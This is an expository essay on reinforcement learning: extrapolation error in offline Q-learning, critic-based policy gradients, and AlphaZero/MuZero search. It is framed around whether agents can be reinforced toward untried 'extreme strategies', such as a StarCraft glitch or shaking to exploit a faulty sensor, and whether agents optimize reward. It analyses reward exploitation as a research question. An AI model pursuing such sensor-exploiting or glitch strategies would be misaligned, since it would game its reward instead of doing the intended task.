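When the learner can act, overestimation partly corrects itself. The learner takes the overrated action because its estimated value is high, gets a worse result than estimated, and lowers the value. In a table with a step size of 0.1, an action estimated at 10 that gives no reward and ends the episode will fall below 1 after about 22 tries. The learner will usually stop sooner, once some other action looks better. Fujimoto and his coauthors note that the error may help, since it leads the learner to states it has little experience of.

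With a fixed dataset, the learner never gets this correction. It can prefer an untried action and raise the value of everything that leads to it without ever observing what the action does. This setting, called offline or batch reinforcement learning, is attractive for tasks such as driving, where records are plentiful and experiments are dangerous.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much the difference matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. The robot can apply a continuous range of forces, so DDPG can't check every action to find the maximum. Instead, it approximates the maximum by training a second network to output actions that the Q-network rates highly.

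In the most telling experiment, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. One agent controlled the robot. The other only watched, but it trained on the same stored data with the same algorithm. The agents started from different random weights, and only the acting agent collected data on the actions it favored. The watching agent did much worse in every trial, across five random seeds. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the acting agent stayed stable.

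The experimenters tried two other datasets. The first held the million steps that an agent had collected during its whole training, with large random disturbances added to its actions for variety. A new agent trained on this data still did worse than the agent that had collected it. The second held a million steps from a fully trained expert. A new agent trained on these steps quickly learned to take actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates shot up, and it failed to learn the task.

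These results suggest that a good part of deep Q-learning's earlier success came from training on data close to the learner's own behavior. The algorithm can in principle learn from data collected by any policy, but in Hopper it needed data on the results of the actions it rated highest.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, and a different simulated robot, HalfCheetah. After training on expert data, the policy earned negative total rewards, even though its Q-values, which estimate future reward, were so large that the researchers plotted their logarithms.

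According to a blog post about the work, Robohub's *Data driven deep reinforcement learning*, the failure persisted when the dataset grew from 10,000 samples to 100,000, and performance got worse as training went on. This suggests that the problem was not simply overfitting to a small dataset. The result makes sense if the cause is missing actions, because a larger sample of expert behavior still contains almost nothing about what happens when a robot does something foolish.

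Random data were safer. Kumar and coauthors found that an ordinary algorithm often did well when trained on steps from a policy that chose actions at random, since such data cover the whole range of actions. Fujimoto and colleagues similarly found that 5,000 random steps were enough for DDPG to learn two very simple tasks. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because if demonstration quality were what mattered, expert data should have worked best.

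Both experiments are from 2019 and used small networks to control simulated robots, but extrapolation error remains a problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, treat it as a central difficulty for algorithms that learn from a replay buffer. They picture the recorded actions as a surface in the space of all possible actions. Small changes along the surface produce actions similar to the recorded ones, while changes at right angles to it move away from the data fastest and cause most of the error. Their algorithm trains a generative model to propose actions along the surface and avoid those at right angles to it. They report competitive results on standard simulated-robot tasks.

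Kim and Lee also point out that, in the theory behind earlier remedies, the guaranteed limit on the error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 for a discount γ of 0.9 but 10,000 for 0.99. The limit describes the worst case, so actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee is very weak for long tasks.

### Making the learner distrust what it hasn't seen

The simplest remedy is to keep untried actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the data. At each step, the model generates ten actions, and the algorithm adjusts them slightly and takes the maximum over only those ten. On every task in their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data.

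Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ stayed too close to the data. Given a million steps of data from a half-trained policy, BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation. Their method, BEAR, permits any action that the data-collecting policy took with reasonable probability, even if that policy took other actions much more often. BEAR did better on the half-trained policy's data, though its performance sometimes declined in long runs.

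A small grid illustrates the compromise. The learner has to reach one corner, but the recorded policy usually walks to another. With an unrestricted maximum, large errors spread from rarely visited squares to well-visited ones. If the learner may only evaluate the recorded policy, the errors stay small, but it learns to value a route to the wrong corner. Allowing any reasonably common action prevents most of the error and still lets the learner find a better route.

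Other remedies leave untried actions in the maximum but lower their values. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of actions in the data. An untried action then supplies the maximum only if its value is still the highest despite this penalty.

Fakoor and colleagues use a narrower penalty. They sample several actions from the current policy and compare the one with the highest Q-value to the recorded action. If the recorded action has a value of 6 and the sampled one has 9, the penalty is the square of the difference, and training lowers the 9 and raises the 6. If the sampled action has a value of 4, there is no penalty, because overrating an action does no harm until the learner ranks it above the recorded one.

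Gulcehre and colleagues go further and remove the maximum from training. They estimate how well the data-collecting policy does and choose the highest-rated action only when they deploy the system, so errors don't compound. They also train the network to rank actions from successful episodes above other actions.

The third premise of the sampled-behavior argument is that nothing else in training gives the extreme strategy credit, and all these methods can make it closer to true. But a learner that avoids untried actions will also miss good ones. *Offline reinforcement learning with implicit Q-learning* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between how much the policy improves and how vulnerable it is to bad estimates, and proposes a method that never evaluates unseen actions.

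### Joining the halves of different trajectories

Q-learning can also join pieces of different trajectories, and so give credit to a sequence of actions that never happened as a whole, even if each action in it was tried.

Suppose a learner has three records. In the first, it starts at A, goes to M, makes a poor choice and gets a reward of 1. In the second, it starts at B, goes to M, makes a good choice and gets 10. In the third, it stops at A and gets 3. It has never gone from A to M and then made the good choice.

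With no discount, the updates give the good choice at M a value of 10 and the poor one a value of 1. The value of going from A to M is the maximum of the two, which is 10. So the learner prefers going to M over stopping, even though it got 1 the only time it went from A to M.

REINFORCE would update the policy differently from the same records. From A, going to M earned 1 and stopping earned 3. If the baseline is the average of the two, going to M has an advantage of −1 and stopping has an advantage of +1, so the update makes going to M less likely, even though it is the better route. The update also makes the good choice at M more likely, because of the record from B. If the policy goes from A to M again, it will therefore have a better chance of getting 10. The better route is reinforced only after the policy follows it from A and gets the 10.

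A policy gradient with a critic falls in between. The critic would assign M a value of 5.5, the average of the two outcomes seen there, which is already enough to favor going to M over stopping.

| Method | Value credited to going from A to M | Favored choice at A |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | Stop, for 3 |
| Policy gradient with a critic | 5.5 | Go to M |
| Q-learning | 10 | Go to M |

The critic also shares information between trajectories, but it averages over what the policy did at M, whereas Q-learning assumes that the learner will make the best choice there.

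Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning can work without any extrapolation. If an action always has the same result in a given situation, and the maximum includes only actions recorded in that situation, Q-learning finds the best policy that can be assembled from the recorded steps. From any recorded situation, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data, and it may combine the best parts of many mediocre attempts.

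This is only safe if M is the same situation in both records. For example, the learner that came from B may have picked up a key on the way and used it at M to open a locked door and get the reward. If the description of M leaves out the key, Q-learning will credit the route from A with that reward, even though a learner taking that route has no key.

The same condition limits what joining can do for Turner's 300-action StarCraft glitch. The situation after the first 150 correct actions might arise only in games that began with those actions, which would leave no other records to join. But the learner could get the two halves from different games if some games reached that situation by other routes. If each action has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance of completing each half is about one in seven million, compared with one in 50 trillion for the whole sequence.

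### Credit without knowledge

The third premise therefore fails for Q-learning. The learner may prefer an untried strategy because joined records give it accurate credit, or an untried action because a neural network gives it credit that has no basis in the data.

Q-learning still can't learn about a reward that no record contains. If the glitch gives a reward of one million but no game in the data triggered it, the million appears in none of the targets. The network might overrate the last action of the sequence by accident, but it might just as easily overrate any of the many other untried actions, most of which do nothing unusual. The size of an extreme strategy's reward doesn't raise its estimated value until someone has collected that reward.

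Extrapolation errors matter more when the learner can act on them. A Q-learner will choose an untried action if its estimated value is high enough, so these errors can also undermine the second premise, that extreme strategies are too improbable to occur in training. Most such trials will yield less than estimated, and the estimate will fall. But a single success can have a large effect, because the replay buffer stores it and the learner can train on it many times without repeating the behavior. With a discount factor of 0.99, one recorded reward of a million at the end of 300 actions could eventually raise the first action's estimated value to about 49,000.

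## Value methods that use only tried actions, and policy gradients that do not

Q-learning gives credit to untried actions because its target contains a maximum, and the maximum is easy to remove. SARSA, a close relative, replaces it with the value of the action that the learner actually takes next:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

SARSA is named after the quantities in its update, *s*, *a*, *r*, *s*′ and *a*′. In the earlier example, where the next actions had values of 1, 5 and 7, the Q-learning target is 8.3 whichever action the learner takes next. The SARSA target depends on that action. It is 8.3 if the learner takes the action valued at 7, and 2.9 if it takes the one valued at 1.

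SARSA still extrapolates a little. The first time the learner takes an action in some situation, the update target for the previous step uses that action's estimated value, which is a starting value in a table or a guess from a network. The learner then sees what the action does and corrects the estimate. Because the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, SARSA in effect uses the maximum to choose actions instead of to compute updates, so it soon tries overrated actions and corrects their estimates.

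SARSA's drawback is that it learns the value of what the learner does, including its exploratory mistakes. According to Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2025), it still finds the best policy if the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often while its exploration gradually fades, which no real agent can do.

SARSA also lacks most of Q-learning's ability to join trajectories. From the three records in the last section, it assigns a value of 1 to going from A to M, because the poor choice followed that move. It therefore prefers stopping at A, which has a value of 3.

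### A high value among recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning, the method in *Offline reinforcement learning with implicit Q-learning*, recovers most of the maximum without asking for the value of any unrecorded action. It trains a second network, *V*(*s*), to summarize the values of the actions recorded in a situation. The two networks minimize these errors, averaged over the data:

- for *V*: *w* × (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))², where *w* is τ if *Q*(*s*, *a*) is above *V*(*s*) and 1 − τ if it is below
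- for *Q*: (*r* + γ *V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))²

If τ is 0.5, errors in either direction count equally, *V* settles at the average, and the method behaves like SARSA. As τ approaches 1, *V* rises toward the highest recorded value. At M, where the two recorded choices are worth 1 and 10, *V* is 1 + 9τ. This is 5.5 for τ = 0.5 and 9.1 for τ = 0.9, so the learner now goes to M. It has credited a route that nobody completed, but every action on it is in the data.

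Values of τ very close to 1 make the optimization harder and the learner more sensitive to noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and guarding against noise. The separate *V* network keeps one lucky outcome from making a reckless action look good, which could happen if the method took a high value directly from the individual targets. *Q* first averages over the outcomes of each action, and *V* then gives more weight to the better actions.

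The last step is to train the policy. Training raises the log-probability of each recorded action with a weight of exp(β(*Q* − *V*)), so the policy imitates the data but favors the better actions in it. With β = 3, an action whose *Q* is one unit above *V* gets a weight of about 20, and one whose *Q* is one unit below gets about 0.05.

Joining parts of different trajectories matters most when no single recorded trajectory is good. The paper tests this with a simulated four-legged robot crossing a maze. On the two datasets from the largest maze, implicit Q-learning had normalized scores of 39.6 and 47.5, while a method that estimates the value of the recorded behavior and improves on it only once scored 0 on both. On simpler walking and running tasks, where some of the data were already close to optimal, the two methods did about equally well.

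Implicit Q-learning still extrapolates in two places. The first is the value function *V*. A robot is almost never in exactly the same situation twice, so most situations in the data come with a single recorded action. *V* must therefore estimate the value of better actions from similar situations, and an action that worked in one of those might fail in this one. The second is the policy network, which outputs a bell curve over actions in the paper's experiments. If a car steers left around a tree in half the data and right in the other half, with equal success, the best-fitting curve averages the two and is centered on driving straight ahead, an action that was not chosen for its estimated value.

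*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the last step. It keeps the two value networks but trains the policy with a DDPG-style objective plus a term that rewards imitation. This brings unrecorded actions back into training, because DDPG improves a policy using the critic's value estimates for actions that need not be in the data.

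### Following the slope of the critic

DDPG, the algorithm from the Hopper experiments, stands for deep deterministic policy gradient. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, designed it for tasks such as moving a robot arm, where seven joints with only three settings each already give 2,187 possible actions. Its policy network outputs a single action, μ(*s*), and training changes the network's weights θ in the direction

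∇*J* ≈ average over stored situations of ∇<sub>θ</sub> μ(*s*) × ∇<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*), evaluated at *a* = μ(*s*)

The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, which gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the estimate. The first factor converts that change in the action into a change in the policy's weights. The formula contains neither a sampled action's log-probability nor a measured result, the two terms that the score-function gradient multiplies together. The situations come from the replay buffer, but the actions are the ones the current policy would choose in them.

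Suppose the action is one number between 0 and 1, such as how hard a robot pushes off the ground. The policy outputs 0.5, and random exploration has produced pushes between 0.4 and 0.6, of which the harder ones did better. A critic trained on those pushes might end up with the estimate

*Q*(*a*) = 1 − (*a* − 0.9)²

which peaks at 0.9. At 0.5 its slope is 0.8. If training can adjust the policy's output directly, with a step size of 0.1, the first update moves it to 0.58 and the second to about 0.64. After ten updates it is at 0.86, although the robot has never pushed harder than 0.6. If the robot in fact falls over whenever it pushes harder than 0.7, nothing in the data would have revealed it.

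REINFORCE would move the same way at first, because 0.6 worked better than 0.4. But each further update would need new pushes, and the falls beyond 0.7 would move the policy back. DDPG normally gets this correction too, because it alternates between acting and updating. But each DDPG update covers a batch of stored situations, most of which differ from the robot's current one, so the policy can change a great deal in those situations before the robot meets anything like them again.

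The two gradients are closer in theory than this suggests. Murphy notes that for a policy that adds noise to a central action, the ordinary policy gradient turns into the deterministic one as the noise shrinks to zero. But that result holds for true Q-values, and DDPG uses a network's estimates. *ACE* (2018), a paper on a related algorithm, points out that a DDPG update isn't guaranteed to improve the policy. In practice it often does. Lillicrap and colleagues used DDPG to solve more than 20 simulated physics tasks, and some runs beat a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics. The critic's estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on hard ones, where DDPG still learned good policies.

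TD3, a successor to DDPG, makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, adds a little noise to the next action in those targets so that a narrow spike in the critic has less effect, and updates the policy less often than the critics. These changes make the estimates more reliable, but TD3 still updates the policy by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

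Soft actor-critic does the same with a random policy. It draws an action *a* by adding scaled noise to the policy's central action, and then adjusts the weights to increase

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − α log π(*a* | *s*)

where α here sets how strongly training favors a spread-out policy. The gradient runs through the critic and back through *a* into the policy's weights. The drawn action is only an input to the critic, and the robot does not carry it out.

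A slope shows only how the critic's estimate changes near the current action, which limits what these methods can reinforce. The policy at 0.5 reaches the peak at 0.9 only because the estimate rises all the way there. A dip at 0.7 could stop it, whereas taking the maximum over a list of actions would skip the dip. So following the slope seems more likely to push ordinary behavior to an extreme than to find a different kind of strategy. If a faulty sensor slightly overstates the robot's speed whenever the robot shakes, the critic's slope will point toward more shaking, possibly well beyond any in the data. No such slope leads to Turner's StarCraft glitch, because partial progress toward it earns no reward.

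### Gradients that sum over every action

A policy that chooses from a short list can use a critic more directly. Instead of sampling an action, the update sums over all of them:

∇*J* ≈ average over situations of Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*) ∇π(*a* | *s*)

With softmax probabilities, this changes each action's logit in proportion to the action's probability and its advantage, as score-function updates do on average, except that the critic estimates the advantage. If the critic is exact, summing over all actions only removes sampling noise.

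If the critic is wrong, the sum passes its errors directly to the policy. The policy in the earlier table chose A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose the critic values A, B and C at 0 and the untried D at 100. With a step size of 1, one update raises D's probability from 1 percent to about 4 percent, and a second raises it to about 93 percent. A sampled update could not have responded to D's value until the policy took D.

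Scaling by probability still limits how much an overestimate can reinforce a very rare action. If D started at a probability of one in a billion, an estimate of 100 would barely change its probability, and the critic would have to overrate D by a factor of many millions to have the same effect.

Turner restricts his essay to model-free policy gradients, but the third premise does not hold for all of them. It fails for DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic and the all-action gradient, because the critic can give credit to an action before it has been tried. It holds for his two examples, PPO and REINFORCE.

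### Do critics err on these actions when the learner can act?

A learner that keeps acting keeps correcting itself, so the experiments on fixed datasets in the last section don't settle this. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured the errors during ordinary training. They trained a TD3 agent to make a simulated dog walk, and kept 5 percent of its steps out of the critic's training as a test set. At intervals they measured the critic's error on those steps. They then reset the simulator to the same situations, let the current policy choose an action in each, simulated the result, and measured the error again.

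The critic did worse on the test steps than on its training data, and worse still on the policy's own choices. The first gap is ordinary overfitting. The second comes from the different actions, since the situations were the same, and it appeared even with one update per real step and the usual protections against overestimation.

A replay buffer can contain plenty of data from both an old policy and a new one but no record of the action the new policy would take in a situation the old policy visited. The critic's update still uses an estimate of that action's value in that situation.

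The overestimation grew as Voelcker and colleagues increased the number of updates per real step from 1 to 8 and 16. The estimates never diverged completely, because new data kept arriving, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade. Voelcker and colleagues describe the policy as carrying out a "quasi adversarial search" for actions that the critic overrates. Each policy update favors actions with higher estimates, whether those actions are actually better or the critic has overestimated them.

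Their remedy supports this diagnosis. They replaced 5 percent of each training batch with a learned model's predictions of what the current policy's actions would do. This closed the gap between the test steps and the policy's own choices, and the early overestimation disappeared. When the predictions used random actions instead, performance fell to about the level of training without any predictions, so the critic needed information about the particular actions the policy now favored.

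Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran into a similar problem in *For SALE*. They gave TD3's networks a richer learned description of each situation and action, and trained the agent online to control a simulated four-legged robot. Rewards rose overall, but individual runs had sudden large drops in reward that coincided with jumps in the estimated value. The size of the action-dependent part of the description affected how severe the jumps were, which fits their explanation that the critic was extrapolating to unfamiliar actions.

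They fixed it by limiting the next action's value in each target to the range of estimates for recorded actions. An overrated action then passes back no more credit than the highest-rated recorded action, so real experience has time to correct the estimate. The limit would also cap the credit from an imagined large reward, though it does not stop the policy from moving toward one.

Both studies used simulated robots with continuous actions, and neither looked for extreme strategies. They show only that online training leaves the critic least reliable on the actions the policy is moving toward, and that the policy acts on those estimates before experience corrects them.

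The table compares the methods so far, leaving aside the effects of shared weights.

| Method | Where candidate actions come from | What scores them | Must someone take an action before training reinforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, GRPO | Samples from the policy | The reward received | Yes |
| PPO | Samples from the policy | The reward, plus a critic's value for the situation reached | Yes |
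| SARSA | Actions the learner takes | The reward, plus the estimated value of the next action taken | Yes |
| Implicit Q-learning | Recorded actions | The reward, plus a high value among recorded next actions | Yes, but not the whole sequence |
| BCQ, BEAR | Actions similar to recorded ones | The critic | No, but it must resemble the data |
| Q-learning | Every available action | The critic | No |
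| DDPG, TD3, soft actor-critic | The policy's current output, shifted along the critic's slope | The critic | No |
| All-action policy gradient | Every available action, weighted by its probability | The critic | No |

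## AlphaZero and MuZero: choosing moves by searching imagined futures

A critic can make an untried action more likely, but it outputs only a number. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero also work out some of what would happen after the action. Before each move, they explore possible continuations without playing them, and training then shifts the policy toward the moves the search favored.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, started with random moves, and learned by playing against itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and it lost none of the 100 games in their match. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou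 and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero, which isn't given the rules, matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

### One decision

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree that starts from the current situation, called the root, and branches with each possible action. For every situation in the tree, a neural network supplies a policy prior, which is the probability it gives each action, and a value, which is its estimate of the eventual result. The tree grows by one situation per simulation, in three steps:

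1. Selection: start at the root and keep following the action with the highest score until it leads to a situation that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Expansion: add the new situation and get its prior and value from the network.
3. Backup: pass the value back along the path, together with any rewards on the way, and update the average value and visit count of each action on it.

The score in the selection step is

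*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value that simulations through action *a* have returned so far, or zero if there have been none. *P*(*a*) is the policy prior, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to the action, and *N* is the total number of visits to all actions in that situation. In MuZero, *c* starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with *N*. The second part of the score is a bonus that is larger for actions the policy favors and shrinks as the search visits them. In a two-player game, the search chooses the opponent's replies in the same way, from the opponent's point of view.

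MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then chooses its real move by visit count, either taking the most visited move or sampling in proportion to the counts. One overly high estimate can raise a move's average value, but a move usually needs repeated good results to collect many visits.

For example, suppose a player has four moves, A, B, C and D, with the same starting probabilities as in the earlier policy-gradient example. A loss scores 0 and a win scores 1. Every simulation through A returns 0.5, every one through B returns 0.4, and every one through C returns 0.8. A simulation through D would return 1. The first simulation goes through A, the move with the highest starting probability.

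| Move | Policy prior | Value a simulation would return | Visits in 800 simulations | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.5 | 83 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.4 | 18 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.8 | 699 | 0.87 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The search starts with A and first tries C after about 36 simulations. After evaluating C, it spends most of its remaining visits there. It never tries D, the winning move, because after 800 simulations D's bonus has grown to only about 0.36, while the other three moves score about 0.80. The search would need more than 3,200 simulations to try D.

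### Strengthening a move without playing it

After the game, AlphaZero trains its network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

along with a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the final result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and *v* is the value the network predicted. In the sum, π(*a*) is each move's share of the search visits, and *p*(*a*) is the policy's probability for it. The first term makes the value estimates match real results. The second makes the policy match the visits.

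If we again treat the logits as numbers that training can adjust independently, one update changes the logit of each move by

(step size) × (π(*a*) − *p*(*a*))

This formula does not include the move the program played. Suppose the program plays A, which has about a one in ten chance if it samples by visit count. With a step size of 1, the update still raises C's probability from 9 percent to about 26 percent and lowers A's from 70 percent to about 51 percent. REINFORCE would have based its update from the same game only on how well A turned out.

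The third premise of the sampled-behavior argument, that nothing else in training gives credit to an untried strategy, therefore fails for AlphaZero by design. But its training still depends partly on the games it actually played. It saves search results only for positions that came up in those games, so it must reach a position before it can strengthen a move there. Its value network learns only from the results of finished games.

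A variant called MuZero Reanalyze takes situations stored from earlier games, runs the search again with the latest network, and uses the new visit counts as the policy's target in 80 percent of updates. A move the program passed over long ago can therefore become more likely without the program playing anything new.

A move that the search never visits gets a target of zero, however good it is. In the example, training the policy to match the visits exactly would remove D. Policy gradients have the same weakness, because if a move's probability is low enough, it isn't tried and its value isn't discovered. The requirement is weaker for the search, which has to consider the move but doesn't have to play it. With 800 simulations and a best alternative worth 0.8, an unvisited move needs a prior of about 2 percent to get a visit.

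AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior during self-play to keep good moves from disappearing in this way. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) made this noise a quarter of the prior at the root for some of their MuZero agents. If D received an average share of the noise, its prior would rise to about 7 percent and the search would soon find that it wins. Because the noise applies only at the root, it helps the search find a single surprising move much more than a long sequence of them.

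### True rules and learned ones

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognize when an imagined game has ended. When the tree reaches checkmate, the search uses the true result instead of the network's estimate. The search can therefore give accurate credit to a forced win a few moves away, even though nobody has played it.

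This kind of search reduces how many actions an agent has to get right by luck. Suppose a program like AlphaZero had an exact copy of StarCraft, including Turner's 300-action glitch. If each correct action had a prior of 0.9 and nothing else distinguished the actions, about nine tenths of the visits would follow the correct action at each step, and 800 simulations would reach about 40 actions ahead. The program would have to get through the first 260 actions by chance before the search could reach the reward. At 0.9 per action, that would happen about once in 800 billion games, compared with once in 50 trillion for the whole sequence. The search improves the odds more than sixtyfold, but they are still hopeless.

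MuZero replaces the rules with a learned world model with three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function gives the policy prior and value for a hidden state. The search works as before, but in imagined hidden states instead of real positions. *OptionZero* (2025) notes that this lets the program plan without extra interaction with the environment, which helps when interaction requires a lot of resources.

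MuZero trains its model on five-step stretches of recorded games, feeding it the actions that were played. It adjusts the three functions so that the predicted rewards match the rewards received, the predicted policy matches the visit counts from the search, and the predicted value matches the later outcome. In board games, that outcome is the final result. In Atari, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those, so part of the target comes from imagined futures.

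The hidden state only has to support the right predictions of reward, value and policy, so it doesn't need to describe the screen or the board. Researchers call such a model value equivalent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that a small model can be good enough for a restricted set of policies, even if it would simulate the environment poorly. As the set grows, fewer models are good enough, and in the limit only the true dynamics are. This restriction is a weakness because an extreme strategy is by definition far from the policies the model learned from.

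A learned model also can't predict a reward unlike anything in its data, except by accident. For example, in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare and hard to reach, MuZero scored 0, while the human testers averaged 4,753. R2D2, a Q-learning program without search, scored 2,061. On Ms. Pacman, where points come constantly, MuZero scored 243,401 and the human testers 6,952. Search is very useful when the model already predicts some rewards, but it doesn't replace finding the first one.

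The model's accuracy also mattered. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect one, even when the search ran a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search leveled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this happened because the Atari models were less accurate.

### Where MuZero's model can be trusted

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model could evaluate behavior unlike the behavior that produced its training data. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft tries to land on a pad, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They used versions in which the same actions always have the same results, so they could compare the total reward the model predicted for any sequence of actions with the total the environment gave.

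The first test used the agents' own behavior, which should be the easiest case. Predictions over a few steps were nearly perfect, but the errors grew steadily with the number of steps, up to the lengths the models had trained on, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policies that had collected their data.

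Next they took situations from the agents' games and tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and every sequence of four in the other two tasks. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and found that the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three tasks throughout training, and the pattern seemed to grow clearer over time, perhaps because the agents' behavior became less varied.

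No sensible player would choose most of those sequences, so a further test used better policies. He and his colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and measured how accurately each saved model evaluated the agent's policy from each point. Every model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the stronger policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards.

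This seriously limits planning. If the model gives a much better policy a low score, searching the model more deeply won't show that the policy is better. The agent has to move toward that policy in stages, collecting new data along the way.

He and colleagues then measured how much the models could help planning. They removed the value network, so the search evaluated each new situation by simulating random play from it. They compared four kinds of search, combining either the learned model or the true one with either the policy prior or a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. They called the search with a uniform prior free search.

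| Task | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by the policy prior, with the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but much worse than with the true model | Beat the policy alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the policy alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy alone |

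With the true model, the prior mainly saved time, because enough simulations made up for its absence, but with the learned model, extra simulations did not quickly make up for it. To find out why, He and colleagues examined the searches of Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. The policy prior kept the search on actions the agent was already likely to take, where the model's errors were smaller. With the uniform prior, the search moved further from those actions and the errors grew.

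In MuZero, the policy prior also limits how much the search can exploit a bad prediction. It works rather like the constraints in offline Q-learning that keep the learner close to its data. As long as the prior is strong, MuZero is unlikely to give much credit to a course of action very different from its past behavior.

These tasks were simple, and the agents lacked the value network they normally rely on. The complete MuZero agents did much better with planning than without it throughout training. He and colleagues also caution that models with other training objectives, such as predicting the next image, may generalize better. Their results are therefore evidence against free search with a value-equivalent model, but not against planning in general.

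### Planning during training and planning during play

In an earlier study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the different uses of search by training versions of MuZero on eight tasks: two Atari games, a smaller version of Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three simulated physical control problems. They scored each version on a scale where 0 percent is a random policy's score and 100 percent is the full program's.

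| Where the program used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, by giving the policy better targets and leading the program into more useful situations. After training, the policy performed nearly as well without search on most tasks, although search remained important in Go and in Acrobot, a task where the program swings up a jointed arm. Very deep search was rarely necessary, and looking two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

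A trained policy may therefore use no search even though much of its behavior comes from moves that were first reinforced in imagined futures. Turner's suggested test measures the share of computation that comes from search during play, so it would miss this.

### Does AlphaZero optimize reward?

Turner's thesis in *Reward is not the optimization target* is about what trained agents pursue. Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, thinks AlphaZero is a clear counterexample to it.

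Branwen's argument starts from the mathematical fact that tree search converges on the best possible play, given enough simulations. The tree eventually reaches the end of every line, where the rules supply the true result, so mistakes in the network's estimates no longer affect the choice of move. In his view, the network is a cache of the search, storing approximate answers so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. A function with a cache still computes the same function, so the system still optimizes the reward. He also points out that such programs give up pieces or territory when ahead if that makes the win safer, and take large risks when behind, which a program optimizing for captures wouldn't do.

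Turner replied that a system doesn't come to directly optimize a reward signal, or care about it, through training a network on the signal and then improving the network's estimates with a search that uses the same network. The system might pursue something that was correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. He agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on the reward itself. He thinks AlphaZero is different, because it still played extremely well without the search.

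Their disagreement depends partly on how many moves ahead the search reaches. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so one move by each side can be played in about 1,200 ways, which is more than 800 simulations could cover. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in its matches. In a minute, that rate would cover every line for about two moves by each side, though the real search follows fewer lines to greater depth. So in the opening, the network's estimates determine the choice of move almost entirely, as Turner says, but a few moves before checkmate the search reaches actual game results, and Branwen's description is correct.

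Convergence under endless search has little bearing on a program that runs 800 simulations, but Branwen has a better argument based on training. The network learns its estimates from the results of real games, and training keeps correcting them, so a habit of capturing pieces would gradually disappear if it lost games. This argument is about the whole system over millions of games, while Turner's claim is about what guides a particular decision, so both can be true.

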